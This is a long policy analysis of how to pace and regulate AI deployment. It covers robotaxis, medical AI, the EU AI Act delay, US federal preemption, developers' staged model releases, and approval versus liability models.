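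Finally, the law should set a review date and specify what happens if officials miss it. A company can withhold its data and wait if the moratorium lapses automatically, but officials can leave the moratorium in place without giving reasons if it continues automatically. As a compromise, the law could let the regulator renew it for a fixed period, but only after publishing the evidence so far and naming what is still missing. If a review had been required every three years, the California DMV would have had to explain its truck ban in 2017, 2020 and 2023.

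## What does it cost to wait?

While a regulator waits, people keep doing the work the AI system would have done, and making mistakes it might have avoided. Such mistakes are common on American roads, where crashes killed 36,640 people in 2025, about 100 a day, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). They are so rare in airline cockpits that waiting does passengers very little harm.

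The harm from a year's delay is much smaller than the whole death toll, however. It is the number of miles the new system would have driven that year, multiplied by the difference between the human crash rate and its own. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars. They drive around 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a national death rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. At that rate, about two people a year would die if humans drove Waymo's miles, so even a flawless fleet of this size would prevent only about two deaths a year. Serious injuries are more common, and Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash roughly every eight days, or about 45 a year.

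Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. A year's pause then would do about five times as much harm as one now. Most of the harm from delaying a young technology therefore comes later, if the delay slows the fleet's growth.

The same reasoning applies to medicine. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more breast cancers per 1,000 women than radiologists working without it. At that rate, a service that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 cancers later if it delayed AI by a year, though some of them would never have done harm. Patients at a clinic with no specialist may lose more from a delay.

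### RAND's forecast

The best-known estimate of the cost of waiting is Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report. It compared letting driverless cars go on sale when they were 10%, 75%, or 90% safer than the average human driver. It ran the comparison in 500 scenarios with different assumptions about the future.

The 10% rule saved more lives in the short term in nearly all scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long term, the stricter rules saved about as many lives as the 10% rule at best, and more than half a million fewer at worst.

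RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early entry | Late entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at entry | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

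The first self-driving cars on sale save few lives directly. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent 0.5% of road deaths, or about 180 a year at the 2025 level. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would prevent 72% of deaths, or about 26,000 a year. Nearly all of the gain from selling early therefore comes from having very safe cars in wide use sooner. This assumes that early sales bring forward wide use and that cars need wide use to improve quickly.

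Waiting would cause few or no extra deaths if self-driving cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but Kalra and Groves thought such improvement implausible. In 2016, Kalra had suggested that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives in the long run, if early use improved them fast enough.

The calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users supply the estimates of how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. Users also supply other assumptions, such as growth in travel and whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

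### What has happened since

No company sold driverless cars to the public in 2020. Waymo kept ownership of its cars and expanded slowly, and it now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That exceeds Kalra and Groves's middle threshold of 75%. Waymo reached it with a fleet that drives about one in every 16,000 American miles, which looks a lot like the possibility Kalra and Groves had called implausible.

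The comparison is limited because Waymo's figure is for injuries, whereas RAND modeled deaths, and because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A car for private buyers would have to handle many more places. Waymo also needed public roads to get this far, so its history supports early use on a small scale much more than it supports selling barely better cars to everyone so that they can improve.

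Human driving has also become safer, which eventually matters for all three rules. TRIP puts the US death rate at 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A car 10% safer than the average driver of 2021 would have had a rate of about 1.24, which is 13% higher than the average driver's rate in 2025. A company that had just met the 10% rule in 2021 would have had to keep improving its cars to keep them safer than the average driver.

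Kalra and Groves worried that deaths early in deployment might turn the public against self-driving cars. Groves said the technology might get "put on ice for 20 years", according to TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. In the two RAND scenarios, late entry comes 20 years after early entry, so a freeze of that length could cancel the whole head start. Kalra concluded that the best safety threshold for deployment probably lay between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

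So far, no crash has had that effect. Uber resumed testing nine months after its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash and the dispute that followed, but Waymo kept expanding and raised $5 billion in debt in October 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a video of a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers became popular on social media the following month. Yet the DMV left the company's city service alone. These cases are too few to dismiss Groves's fear, and a crash that killed a busload of people might have a very different effect.

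### Does waiting teach anyone anything?

Early use may make a system safer, as RAND assumed, and it may also reveal unknown dangers. Economists disagree about whether a society learns of such dangers by using a technology or by letting time pass.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. In the model, society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however few sectors use the technology. Suppose people initially believe there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that the harm would take five years on average to appear. After five years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8%,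 and after ten to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the technology when

gain from using it now > *μλη* × loss from being stuck with it

Here *μ* is the current belief that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. At first *μ* is high, so only sectors with little to lose should adopt. The others should follow as *μ* falls, so the best pace of adoption is slow at first and faster later.

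Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, while a short delay takes away little of its long-run benefit. Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore part of the damage. If regulators cannot tax each sector separately, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that prohibiting use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough may help.

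If a sector can always switch back, *η* is zero and the model gives no reason to wait. That conclusion is too lenient for medicine or roads, because a hospital cannot undo the deaths that led it to withdraw a program.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence of harm arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Under these assumptions, slower adoption also slows learning.

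Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system brings benefits of 10 a year and has a 26% chance of also doing harm of 40 a year. The expected harm is 10.4 a year, so the system would not be worth using if nobody could learn whether it was harmful. But if a year of full use would reveal the harm, and people could then stop, society would lose 0.4 on average in the first year and gain 7.4 on average in the second, because there is a 74% chance that the system is harmless and stays in use.

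If people could not stop, full use would lose 0.8 over the two years. The best choice would be to start at about half scale and expand only if no harm appeared, which would gain about 1.4 in expectation. The chance to learn can therefore justify a limited start even when adoption is permanent and the odds look slightly bad.

The table gives Gans's general results. Each entry compares the best pace with the best pace if nobody could learn anything.

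| How society learns of harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm; otherwise faster, unless the outlook is very bad |
| In the lab or with time | No change | Slower if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm; otherwise no change |

Robotaxis are closest to Gans's case where learning comes through use and adoption can be reversed. The construction-zone fault appeared once the cars were carrying passengers on freeways, and the DMV could order them off. Single-pilot airliners are closer to the opposite case in the table, since airlines can test the technology with both pilots present but could not easily reverse the change.

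Medicine falls somewhere in between. Researchers can use stored mammograms to measure how often a program is right, but not to learn how radiologists will behave after a year of working with it. Gans accepts that lab learning is harder when people change their behavior in response to AI. But people learn from use only if somebody measures the results. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis program before an outside team discovered how many patients it missed.

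Gans's argument also needs a regulator who can act quickly. Suppose a fault causes one incident a month in a fleet of 4,000 cars, and the regulator acts a month after the third incident. A fleet of 20,000 would reveal the fault sooner, reaching its third incident in under three weeks instead of three months. But it would then have about five more incidents before the regulator acted, compared with one for the smaller fleet, so it would do twice as much harm in total.

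### How hindsight affects regulators

Officials who set the pace of deployment have reputations to protect. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1973 that drug regulators worry only about approving a bad drug, because the public sees the people it kills but not those who die for lack of a good one. His argument fits robotaxis well. Newspapers around the world reported Elaine Herzberg's death, but nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided.

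Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, starts from a less one-sided view, since patient groups now criticize the FDA for slow approvals too. Malladi shows that a regulator may delay or limit approval even when critics punish both mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, the regulator knows how good or bad a product might be but cannot say how likely each outcome is. The regulator therefore tries to keep the worst possible criticism as small as possible, and can approve the product for any share of the market. The best share is

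gain if the product is as good as possible / (that gain + loss if it is as bad as possible)

Suppose a new drug might be as much as 30 units better than the existing treatment or as much as 10 units worse. The regulator would approve it for 75% of the market. If the drug proved excellent, critics could complain that a quarter of the market went without it, a loss of 7.5 units. If it proved harmful, they could complain that three-quarters of the market was exposed to it, also a loss of 7.5 units. The regulator could achieve the same balance by approving the drug for everyone after a delay.

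The regulator in this example is protecting itself from blame, and neither the limit nor the delay produces any evidence. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist whose supervisor refused to approve a new type of insulin after only four months of review. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "people will say we rushed it, and we'll be toast". The agency's reviews have taken from a week to 82 months after companies had submitted all their evidence, although nearly all drugs at that stage eventually won approval. Some of the slow reviews may have been more difficult.

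Outsiders can mistake hedging for staged rollout because both admit a product to part of the market. Malladi uses the model to explain why regulators support sandboxes from which they learn little. If an agency publishes in advance what evidence would allow the next stage, the two are easier to tell apart and officials have less room to hedge.

### What companies and taxpayers pay

Clear criteria also save money. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices in the United States, the economist Ariel Stern reported that the first product of a new kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published guidelines for that kind of device. Small firms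 were also less likely to be first, as one would expect if being first costs them relatively more.

Testing rules can favor large firms for a similar reason. The American Transportation Research Institute put the average cost of running a truck at $2.26 a mile in 2024. At that rate, the million test miles that California requires before deployment would cost about $2.3 million, not counting engineers and sensors. That is about $113,000 per truck for a company that wants to run 20 trucks, and $113 per truck for one that wants to run 20,000. Letting several firms that use the same driving system share one body of evidence may be a better remedy than letting small firms test less, because a small firm's truck is just as heavy and can do as much harm in a crash.

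Regulatory paperwork also has fixed costs. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing a typical €170,000 high-risk system into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm without one. Both sets of figures are forecasts made before anyone had complied with the law. Medical device makers generally have quality management systems already, so the setup cost would fall mostly on newcomers.

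Companies can also move to places with looser rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber trucked cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed Herzberg 15 months later. California had reduced the risk on its own roads, but some of that risk moved to Arizona. Similarly, Aurora began running driverless freight trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, when California still banned even supervised tests of such trucks, so Texas got both the early investment and the early risk. Neither case shows how often strict rules drive companies away, since firms also choose places for their weather, customers and roads.

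Uncertainty about future rules may discourage investment before any rule takes effect. Gans cites the fall in implant patenting that Galasso and Luo measured, but suppliers' fear of lawsuits caused that fall, so it is weak evidence about the effect of permits.

Someone also has to pay for the officials' time. The FDA charges device makers for review, and Congress's 2022 agreement with the industry provided for about $1.78 billion in fees for all kinds of devices over five years. In fiscal year 2026, a standard application for a high-risk device costs about $579,000, while the simpler route that most AI devices take costs about $26,000. Small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. California charges $3,275 to expand a driverless permit. If an official's time costs $100 an hour, that pays for about 33 hours, which seems little for checking a safety case that covers 14 areas. The public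 has to pay for any additional time or accept a quicker review.

### Who bears the risk, and who gains

The people who benefit from a deployment are often not the people it puts at risk. On freeways, Waymo's riders got shorter trips while road workers faced the danger, so the trade-off in the DMV's November order is easy to defend.

The balance is less clear for pedestrians and cyclists, who accounted for 21% of US road deaths in 2025, according to TRIP. They never agreed to share the street with driverless cars or with drunk drivers. If Waymo's reported reduction in pedestrian injuries holds up elsewhere, they have a great deal to lose from a long delay. If the cars are instead slightly worse than human drivers, a possibility Kalra raised in 2016, deploying them now would put pedestrians and cyclists in more danger so that other people could be safer later.

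Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of its miles there had no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Those empty miles add traffic and some risk for other road users, though human taxis also drive empty between fares. Taxi and truck drivers may lose their jobs, while the savings on wages go to companies and their customers.

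In medicine, the patient usually bears the risk and receives the health benefit, but the hospital keeps the money it saves. A hospital might gain from a program that reads scans slightly less well than its doctors if the program is much cheaper. Patients would benefit overall only if the hospital spent the savings on something that helped them more than the less accurate readings harmed them, such as screening people it currently turns away.

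A person hit by a robotaxi can sue the company. A person hit by a drunk driver who would otherwise have taken a robotaxi can sue the driver, but has practically no claim against the agency that kept the robotaxi off the road. Lawsuits therefore give officials and companies some idea of the harm from acting too soon, but none of the harm from waiting. An agency could publish an estimate of the harm from waiting with each decision to wait. The DMV could not yet do this for Waymo's freeway service, because the company's published comparison leaves that service out.

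## What can delay, override or escape a restriction?

A restriction protects people only while it is in force and covers the system that could hurt them. Legislators can postpone it, and a higher level of government can override it. A general-purpose AI model can also fall outside rules written for specific uses.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law covering that product requires an outside body to assess the product. Most software that reads medical scans qualifies. The Act also lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including sorting emergency patients, dispatching ambulances, keeping water, gas and electricity supplies safe, hiring, and border control.

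The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document how it works and build in automatic logging. The provider must also make human oversight possible and achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to the use. Each system must be checked against these requirements before it goes on sale, and the provider can do this check itself for most stand-alone uses. A hospital or utility that uses the system must follow its instructions, assign competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months.

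The original start date was August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. Nine days before the first date, the EU's Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, places both new dates in the amended Article 113 of the Act, so they are binding law and not just a plan in the preamble.

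Lawmakers explained in the preamble that technical standards and guidance were late, and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Act's wording is general, so without official standards both companies and inspectors have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it complies.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities voiced concern about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had already condemned the wider package of changes as a historic rollback of digital rights. The missing standards are a better reason to delay some duties than others. A company may need a standard to know how accurate a triage program must be, but it can keep logs without one.

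The European Commission had proposed to start the rules once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the argument for another postponement will be the same as in 2026.

The delay also enlarges a lasting exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A triage program first sold in November 2027 could reach hundreds of new clinics in 2029 under the old rules. Its maker has a reason to hurry the launch and then put off improving the program, because a major redesign would trigger the new requirements. Under the Act as passed in 2024, systems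 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Other rules still apply in the meantime. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the postponement does not affect the Act's prohibitions or its duties for developers of general-purpose models. Medical device law still requires approval for a program that reads scans. A program that helps run a water network may not need comparable approval, so the delay probably matters more there.

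Most of the AI Act's requirements never applied directly to cars and aircraft. They apply to these products only once the EU writes them into its vehicle and aviation laws, which should happen "in due course", according to the preamble. The July regulation moved machinery into the same group but set a deadline of August 2, 2028 for the equivalent requirements.

### Can Washington overrule the states?

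American states wrote most of the rules described so far for driverless vehicles, therapy apps and insurers' software, so federal preemption could override many of them at once. The main federal measures differ in legal force and in what they would leave to the states.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it displaces or would displace | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | In effect | Nothing directly; it supports lawsuits against states and conditions on their funding | Every law that survives in court |
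| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | For three years, laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | General laws, and rules on what happens after deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | State rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for the most advanced models | Most rules on particular uses, such as driving or therapy |
| Federal vehicle safety law of 1966 | In force | State standards that differ from a federal one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance | Licensing, traffic law, insurance and most claims for damages |

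In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later, he issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

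A president can't repeal a state law by order. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it can displace a state law. The privacy group EPIC was still making this argument in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order. But the order can have an effect even if the government never wins in court, because a legislature that fears a lawsuit or a loss of funds may drop a bill.

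Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the president can't do. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate their use and deployment (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

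The line between development and use is not entirely clear. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model meets the applicable safety thresholds. California's permits seem to regulate use, since they concern how cars operate on public roads. But a company could argue that a rule requiring 50,000 test miles before deployment regulates this kind of evaluation, and therefore development.

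Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does, not just its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule on chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace AI laws in Texas and Colorado, as well as the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's therapy ban and California's law on insurers look more likely to survive, because they govern who may offer therapy or deny care.

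The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On July 23 its sponsors introduced a more targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents as a single national standard for catastrophic risk (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses. Democrats will then hold both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change but thinks a federal standard could follow.

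### Vehicles, devices and damages

Under federal law, NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. NHTSA has not set a standard for how well such a system must drive, which leaves California room to require permits. If NHTSA set one, manufacturers could argue that California's safety case requirements were void because they covered the same aspect of performance.

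Congress has considered going further. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed it. In August 2026 the American Trucking Associations was backing another bill, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Meanwhile, states were writing their own rules for driverless trucks (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). The DMV's order against Waymo in November showed that states can still act on their own.

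Preemption can also block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims over its design and labeling. In 1996, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market by a simpler route, in which the maker shows that a device is similar to an older one. Most AI devices take the simpler route, so injured patients can generally still sue. If the FDA moved these devices to full approval, review would be stricter, but patients could lose much of their right to damages unless Congress changed the law.

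### One national rule or fifty experiments?

A truck that runs from Phoenix to Los Angeles uses the same software in both states, so testing it twice under different rules adds cost without necessarily adding safety. National rules would avoid this duplication and make better use of scarce experts. Bullock argues that the federal government at its worst can manage complex regulation across state lines far better than Illinois can at its best. Illinois requires outside audits of advanced AI, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write the detailed rules that auditors would need.

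The states' best argument against federal preemption is that they have passed laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls them laboratories of democracy and finds that their most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones close to industry practice succeeded. Some of the draft federal act's transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's law. That law would not have existed if Congress had barred state AI laws in 2025, as some members wanted. State lawmakers were also worried about the June draft, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

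A three-year bar would also stop states from responding to dangers that appear during those years. Bullock considers this the draft's biggest fault and would accept preemption if a federal rule on the same subject replaced each preempted state rule. That test seems sensible for vehicles too. A national braking standard could replace fifty state ones, but a federal law that voided California's permits and kept only voluntary self-assessments would let companies make the most important decisions about robotaxis. States also know things a national agency would find hard to learn, such as how a city's fire crews work or where snow hides the lane markings.

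### When nobody has approved the task

Regulators that approve products by intended use miss general-purpose models, whose developers may state no purpose more specific than answering questions. A nurse can ask such a model to convert a dose, and an engineer at a power company can ask it in what order to open and close a substation's switches. No regulator has checked the model for either job. The developer has not sold a medical device or a control system, and may warn users in its terms of service not to rely on the answers.

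American device law mostly governs makers and what they claim for their products, and leaves doctors largely free to decide how to practice, including which tools to consult. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving a provider's duties to an organization that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A hospital that used a chatbot to sort emergency patients would therefore have to document the system and manage its risks. But the hospital has no access to the training data and may not know that a doctor is using the chatbot on a phone. The EU has also postponed this rule, along with others.

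A maker's stated purpose can also take a specialized product outside the rules. Under the July regulation, an AI system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. The maker of a program that adjusts pressure in a water network could call it an energy-saving tool and argue that it falls outside the high-risk class, even though a wrong setting could burst a main.

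Approving every task separately would be impractically slow. Suppose a hospital's staff use one model for 40 tasks, and a regulator wants 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 on each task. By the 3/*n* rule, each task would need 3,000 cases without a serious error, or 120,000 in all. The regulator could concentrate on the few tasks where an error could kill a patient, but the hospital would first have to find out what its staff use the model for.

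### Developers who stage their own releases

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's ability to hack. It gave access to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco (ITPro, *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*), so that they could secure their software first. On June 9, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a possible high-risk use, a weaker model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before this release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

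OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Both companies gave up or delayed revenue, which suggests that voluntary stages can have an effect. Voluntary stages can also begin immediately, while legislation takes years. But the developer chooses the test, grades the results, decides how much to publish, and can shorten a stage when a competitor launches. By contrast, California's permits bind every robotaxi company, so none can gain an advantage by skipping the supervised miles, and a company that misrepresents its safety data can lose its permit.

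A developer's release stages may also have little to do with the danger in a given sector. Fable 5's safeguards target hacking and sensitive biology, so they would not stop a nurse from acting on a wrong dose suggested by the model. The move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 did not require evidence about how the model performs in a hospital.

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day. GovConWire, citing The Verge, attributes the order to concern about jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced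 AI models* (2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The June order had the force of law but few of the other features of a staged rollout. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, and Bullock objects that Anthropic got no due process. The DMV's order against Waymo, by contrast, was narrow and came with a right to a hearing. Under the June order, a hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight for reasons unrelated to medicine.

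Governments are adding requirements, but few make developers get permission before releasing a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. These laws are easy to satisfy. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's by giving only a cursory description of its practices. The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits nationwide. The White House has called for the National Security Agency to lead voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities before release, and some officials have considered compulsory licensing like the FDA's. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need the Commission's permission to launch.

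### Staff, data and independence

The EU's postponement shows that a restriction can be delayed when the people who are to enforce it are not yet in place. The July regulation adds to the work of the Commission's AI Office, which will supervise many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The regulation's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget process. In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Agencies can also lose expertise quickly. In February 2025, the FDA dismissed medical device staff, including AI specialists, and about a week later asked some of them to come back.

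Regulators also depend on companies for data, as the Cruise case showed. General-purpose models make this harder, because the developer may have a record of what a doctor asked, while the hospital knows what happened to the patient. Neither can tell from its own records whether the advice did harm. A regulator would need both sets of records, the power to link them, and a lawful way to protect patients' privacy.

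A regulator short of staff may let companies do part of its job. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on authorized Boeing employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that several of the authorized employees knew this, but it found no evidence that they had told the agency. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over such employees and prohibited companies from putting undue pressure on them.

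Auditors of AI companies face a similar conflict of interest. Under Illinois's law, the developer pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Under the draft federal act, the government would license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, but the act does not make clear what a developer must do if an auditor finds its precautions inadequate.

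## Which instrument suits which conditions?

A regulator can learn about a product by requiring tests before launch or by watching what happens afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how to combine the two and when to add liability. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Evidence arrives gradually, from tests before launch and from use afterwards. Tests cost money, while use costs nothing extra to observe but does harm if the product is bad.

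The right decision depends on the current probability that the product is good, and the best policy has three thresholds:

- Before launch, abandon the product if the probability falls to *s*.
- Launch it if the probability rises to *S*.
- After launch, withdraw it if the probability falls to *z*.

Henry and colleagues prove that *s* ≤ *z* ≤ *S*. Suppose the thresholds are 30%, 60% and 90% (invented figures). A product with a 70% chance of being good should stay on the market if it is already there, but should not launch if it isn't. This is because a product that hasn't launched can be tested again, whereas withdrawal in the model is final. Real regulators can often send a product back to testing, as California did with Waymo's freeway service, so they can reasonably withdraw it sooner than the model suggests.

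An unregulated firm in this model earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it would skip the tests, launch at once and never withdraw. If the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it liable for all the harm from a bad one corrects all three decisions without requiring approval. But if much of the benefit goes to other people, including customers who would have paid more than the price, full liability makes the firm abandon or withdraw good products too readily.

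Approval lets the regulator set the launch and withdrawal thresholds directly, but the firm still decides how long to keep paying for tests. When others receive little of the benefit, the firm tests poor products for too long, hoping for a run of good results that will get them approved. Some liability discourages this. The best amount of liability shrinks as the benefit to others grows, and beyond a certain point it is zero because the firm has too little reason to test. The regulator should then also approve more readily, and withdraw more slowly, than it would if it ran the tests itself.

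Henry and colleagues find a similar pattern in practice. Most consumer products need no approval, but their makers face lawsuits. Drugs, which they rank highest for benefits to others, go through long trials, but drugmakers rarely pay damages unless they hid something. Several governments promised to protect the makers of COVID-19 vaccines from claims. Aircraft fall in between. Liability is important, and Henry and colleagues describe certification as lenient. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which was certified 394 days after its first flight. Its two crashes show that a common practice can resemble the model's advice and still be bad.

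The model also leaves out some of the difficulties that matter most for AI, because it assumes that the firm can always pay, that its test results are public, and that the regulator wants only what is good for society. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also finds that liability often does better than restrictions set in advance, but a start-up with few assets would escape much of that liability. Where a firm has too little reason to test, the regulator can offer a subsidy instead of relaxing its standard.

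### Should approval protect a company from lawsuits?

The US Supreme Court has reached opposite conclusions for medical devices and drugs on whether regulatory approval protects manufacturers from injury lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the heart catheter case, it sided 8–1 with the maker of a fully approved device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it ruled 6–3 that approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer. Diana Levine had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury had found the label's warning inadequate.

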